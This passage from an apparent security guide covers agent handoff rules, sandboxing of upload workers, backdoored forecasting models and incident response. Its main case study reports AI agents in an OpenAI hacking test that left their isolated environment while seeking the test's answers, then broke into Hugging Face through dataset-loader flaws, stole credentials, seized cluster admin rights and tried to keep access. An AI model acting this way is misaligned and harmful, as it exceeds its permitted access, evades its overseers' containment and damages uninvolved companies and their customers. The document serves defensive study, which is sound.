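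The messages in that test caused some violations and prevented others. Replacing messages that recommended direct action with a neutral message cut violations from 218 to 21 across 219 cases. Replacing messages that recommended dealing with prerequisites first raised violations from 0 to 39 across 713 cases. Blocking all communication would therefore have removed useful warnings too.

In another test from the same study, telling agents to check prerequisites before acting lowered violations by 8.9 percentage points, but it also lowered success on harmless tasks by the same amount.

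Another approach is to judge the sender by its record. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) combined message filtering with a rule that removed any agent if more than 80% of its last 20 messages were flagged. In one setting, the combination cut attack success from 90.3% to 1.8%. The removal rule suits agents that misbehave persistently, but it would not catch an honest evaluator that relays one malicious file, and one file may be enough for an attack to succeed.

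Under the handoff rule, agents can still exchange findings, warnings and suggestions, provided that none of this text can authorise an action. The company should enforce the rule first for running code, issuing credentials, deploying a model and paying a submitter, where a mistake could do serious damage. The orchestrator can still receive the evaluator's score, because ordinary code outside the container calculates it and a fixed rule releases only that number. The evaluator can request a storage key, but a person must see that the request originated in firm 12's wheel before deciding whether to grant it.

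## Isolating the machines that open uploads

Some program has to open every file that intake accepts, and eventually one of those files will do something the earlier checks missed. The harm then depends on what data the machine that opened it can read and what other systems it can reach. The best-documented example is a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began with an uploaded dataset and ended with the attackers in control of several clusters, groups of machines that run containers managed by a program called Kubernetes.

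### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's automated workers process uploaded datasets so that people can preview and search them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, was the first public account of a break-in at the company and attributed it to an AI agent system of unknown origin. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. During the test, the agents left an environment that OpenAI had designed to keep them off the internet. Both companies concluded in July that the agents had been looking for the test's solutions.

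On 27 July 2026, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the timeline's summary, which describes two ways into the same dataset loader.

The first involved HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets. An HDF5 file can keep its raw data in a separate file and store only that file's path. The agents uploaded a dataset with paths that pointed to the worker's own files. The worker read those files and returned their contents through Hugging Face's public interface, as it would for any dataset. This gave the agents the worker's source code and its environment variables, which contained passwords and access tokens.

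The second route was a template in the dataset's configuration. The worker evaluated it with Jinja2, the library that also made some chat templates dangerous, and the template ran the agents' code. The stolen source code showed how the worker handled configurations, which may have helped the agents find this route.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of recovered actions for each day and the times (in UTC) of the main events.

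| Date | Recovered actions | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | The agents set up a base outside Hugging Face |
| 10 July | 1,135 | They gather information |
| 11 July | 7,677 | They take full control of one machine (19:53), join the internal network (21:23) and become administrators of several clusters (22:43) |
| 12 July | 3,892 | They explore the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | They copy data out and try to keep their access until Hugging Face cuts them off |

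The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and became cluster administrators the same day. They relied mostly on credentials and permissions they found along the way. To take over the first machine, they asked Kubernetes for a privileged container with access to the host's files, and Forkast reports that no policy blocked the request. Less than three hours later, they used a stolen credential for a shared account that someone had mistakenly put in Kubernetes' unrestricted administrator group.

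Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. On the busiest day, the agents averaged about five a minute. They could try many weak ideas, and the few that worked were hard to pick out among the failures.

Hugging Face found that the agents had read five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the test, and some records of searches on its dataset server. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the five datasets are a poor measure of how far the agents got. The agents also read an internal database, opened a stored secret that contained 136 keys, and gained permission to change source code. Hugging Face found no unauthorised code changes and no changes to public models, datasets or packages, and its published container images still matched their expected digests. These findings come from the company's own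 investigation and cover only the systems and logs it examined.

The agents also ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result, according to Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline and is quoted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). A hostile attacker with the same access could have deleted or altered data, so the limited damage is weak evidence that the defences worked.

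### Why a rule about web addresses did not help

Hugging Face's loader had an allowlist of web addresses from which a dataset could fetch data. The allowlist blocked the agents' initial attempts, reported by Elastic, to make the worker contact the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a machine can obtain its own settings and temporary credentials.

The agents then switched to local file paths and template evaluation, neither of which involves a web address to compare with the list. The worker evaluates templates inside its own process, without fetching anything.

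Once the agents could run code, the allowlist also stopped restricting web addresses, because it was part of the loader and the agents' code could open connections without the loader. According to noze, the agents then took credentials from the metadata service, which the allowlist had earlier protected. A firewall rule outside the worker would have applied to both the loader and the agents' code.

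Network defences were irrelevant to how the agents got in, but they mattered afterwards, so Forkast goes too far in concluding that they were irrelevant to the attack. A block on outgoing traffic forced the agents to relay their messages through a public app on Hugging Face's own site. Hugging Face has since blocked the metadata service for all containers in the cluster, which would have removed one source of credentials had it been in place during the attack.

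Updating the HDF5 library would not have prevented the file reads, and a scanner for outdated libraries would have found nothing wrong. Heber (2026), who directs the organisation that maintains HDF5, explains that the library behaved as documented and ran no code for the attacker, and that Hugging Face fixed the problem in its own software. The HDF Group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* describes the incident as a confused deputy problem, because the worker used its own permissions to read files for the attacker.

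The HDF Group advises services to reject external storage unless they need it, and to be equally careful with links to other files, datasets assembled from several files, and plugins. An inspection tool should list such references without following them. ONNX models with weights in separate files need the same treatment. An intake team should find out what a file in each accepted format can make the loader open, fetch or evaluate, and turn off whatever legitimate submissions don't use.

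### What removing loading scripts settled

A dataset on Hugging Face could once include a loading script, a Python file that downloaded and arranged the data. The script ran on the machine of anyone who loaded the dataset with remote code allowed. In July 2025, a year before the break-in, Hugging Face dropped support for these scripts in version 4.0 of its `datasets` library.

This closed the simplest route. The new version of the library no longer runs a dataset's Python file automatically when someone loads the dataset, which deals with poisoned scripts like those *Models Are Codes* found in 2024. Computers with older versions can still run them.

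After the change, the loader still had to interpret the data files and configuration of a dataset without a script, and in July 2026 the agents needed only those.

Loading scripts were probably not involved, although the first public notice suggests they were. It described one of the two routes as "a remote-code dataset loader", which sounds like an old loading script, and counted both routes as code execution. The timeline published 11 days later, which is more detailed and agrees with Heber's account, describes the first route as a file read.

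### Designing a worker

The agents' success depended on a series of ordinary weaknesses, most of which have well-known remedies.

| What the agents used | What would have limited them |
|---|---|
| Passwords and tokens in the worker's environment | A worker with no long-lived credentials |
| The cloud metadata service | A network rule that blocks it for every worker |
| Permission to start a privileged container | No cluster token on the worker, and a policy that refuses privileged containers |
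| One account with administrator rights in several clusters | A separate account for each cluster, with only the rights it needs |
| Connections to public websites | No outbound network by default |
| The worker's normal output | A worker that can read only the upload |

The last row matters most for the HDF5 route. The agents needed no outside connection to steal the first passwords, because the worker returned them in a dataset preview. Cutting a worker off from the network therefore isn't enough if it can still read secrets and return results.

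A worker doesn't need credentials if another program moves its files. At the forecasting company, a small delivery service could copy each upload into the worker's environment, wait for the worker to finish, and collect the result from one folder. The service holds the storage password but never parses the upload, so a malicious PDF or model has few ways to compromise it. If the worker has to store a large result itself, the service can give it permission to write one file that expires after a few minutes.

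Short-lived credentials help only if the attacker can't make new ones. At Hugging Face, the agents found a signing key among a cluster's secrets and used it to create their own valid tokens. Signing keys therefore belong in a separate service, where workers can't read them. Kubernetes also gives each container a cluster token by default, so the operator has to turn off this setting for workers.

The network rule should block every destination except any the worker needs. Blocking known malicious sites would not have stopped these agents. According to noze, they sent their messages through more than a hundred temporary addresses on a public web service, as well as text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself, all of which have good reputations.

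The service should open each upload in its own environment and delete that environment afterwards, but an attacker can then upload another file. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes at length from a timeline that describes how the agents' working environments kept starting from scratch and how the agents rebuilt their tools each time. The service should therefore also limit how many failed uploads an account can make before a person reviews them.

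Limits on time, memory, disk space and the number of processes stop a file from tying up the worker. The company can measure how much of each resource the most demanding legitimate submissions use and set each limit at a few times that level. If a file exceeds a limit, the service should reject it instead of retrying it on a larger machine.

Everything the worker produces is untrusted, including its error messages. Code inside the worker can write any result or put a malicious file in the output folder. The delivery service should accept only the expected types of output, check their size, and send any files back through the intake checks.

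A worker with such a narrow job is also easier to monitor. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, recommends watching for a worker that starts a command shell or a download tool, since ordinary processing rarely needs either. Hugging Face's tools produced warnings during the attack, but the system did not raise their priority or connect them quickly enough. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes, including at weekends.

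### Choosing a sandbox

Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so a single kernel flaw can let a malicious upload escape. The other common types of sandbox put a layer between the upload and that kernel.

A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is an ordinary program that intercepts a container's requests and handles most of them itself. The host's kernel receives far fewer requests from the upload, so the upload can reach fewer of its flaws. Interception slows programs, particularly those that open many files.

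A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel, and the processor keeps its memory separate from the host's. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break the program that runs the microVM, such as Amazon's Firecracker, to reach the host.

WebAssembly is a format for compiled code. The program that runs the code gives it a separate block of memory and only the functions the operator chooses to provide. If those don't include a function for opening files, the code can't open any unless it exploits a flaw in the program that runs it.

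| Sandbox | Barrier between the upload and the host | Main cost | Possible use in the forecasting company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Restrictions enforced by the shared kernel | Very little | Code written in-house |
| User-space kernel | A program that handles most requests itself | Slower file and network access, and some incompatible programs | Extracting text and rendering PDFs |
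| Small virtual machine | A separate kernel and hardware protection | Extra memory and a short start-up | Wheels, images, pickles and Python from model repositories |
| WebAssembly | A short list of permitted functions | Software has to be compiled for it | Small parsers, such as an image decoder |

Starting a minimal virtual machine for each file takes little time or memory. Firecracker's specification limits startup to 125 milliseconds and memory overhead to 5 MiB per machine. At that speed, starting a separate machine for each of the 800 files in the company's 200 bundles would take 100 seconds in total. In practice, each machine takes longer to be ready because it must also load Python, a machine-learning library and the model. An ordinary container would also need to do much of that loading, so the company should time a complete evaluation in each type of sandbox before ruling one out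 as too slow.

Compatibility is often the harder problem, because large machine-learning libraries generally need a lot of work to run in WebAssembly. Models that need a graphics processor also need access to its driver, which gives an attacker more software to target. The company could give such a model a whole graphics processor in a virtual machine and reset it between submissions, but it could then run fewer evaluations at once.

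A stronger sandbox would not have fixed the main problems at Hugging Face. The worker's passwords were inside its container, so they would have been inside a virtual machine too. The agents also took over the first machine with a request that Kubernetes accepted, which they could have made from any sandbox that held the same credentials. A team should therefore remove the credentials before choosing a sandbox.

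### A model that behaves well in the sandbox

Isolating a machine confines any code that an upload runs, but it can't reveal that a model is backdoored. A backdoored model causes harm later, when the company uses its false forecast to buy electricity.

The company can limit this harm by checking forecasts before anyone acts on them. Suppose a simple in-house method predicts demand of 30,500 megawatts and the purchased model predicts 20,000. The purchased model's forecast is 34% lower, so a rule that holds any forecast differing from the simple one by more than 15% would stop it. An attacker who knew the rule could choose an error of 14%, which might still be expensive. A tighter limit would reduce that loss but would also hold more untampered forecasts on unusual days, when a better model is most useful.

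### When a malicious file gets through

Investigators need a log-analysis model that they have already tested. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, keeping the stolen credentials in-house. The forecasting company should choose a model that it can run itself before an incident occurs. It should give the model no access to tools, because the logs may contain text meant to manipulate the model.

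When the company discovers a malicious file, it should take the following steps, doing the first two immediately.

1. **Block the file by digest.** The harness should refuse the file for every agent, under any name. Block the digests of the files inside it too, and keep one copy in isolated storage for the investigation.
2. **Cut off the machines that opened it.** Disconnect them from the network, save their logs and memory, and then rebuild them from a trusted image. Stop any job that is waiting to resume from their saved state.
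3. **Replace every credential they could reach.** Don't wait for proof that the attacker took a particular one. The agents at Hugging Face encoded their data, and noze reports that an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators later recovered. Replace signing keys as well, or the attacker can go on making valid tokens.
4. **Find everything that received or came from the file.** The handoff records should show which agents used it and which files they made from it. Search caches, agents' memory, saved state, container images and backups, where a renamed or converted copy may have a different digest. Recheck any score or decision that depended on the file.
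5. **Fix the route and test the fix.** Hugging Face closed both loader paths, rebuilt the affected machines and tightened the rules for what could run on its clusters. The company should try a harmless version of the same upload to confirm that the worker now refuses it.
6. **Notify everyone who downloaded the file.** Give them the digest, the dates when it was available, what it could have done and what they should replace. Include other companies' agents, whose operators may not know that they fetched it. Send the first notice before the investigation is complete, and date any corrections. Hugging Face published its first notice three days after the last recovered action, advising users to replace their access tokens, and later corrected its account of how long the attack lasted and what the five datasets contained.
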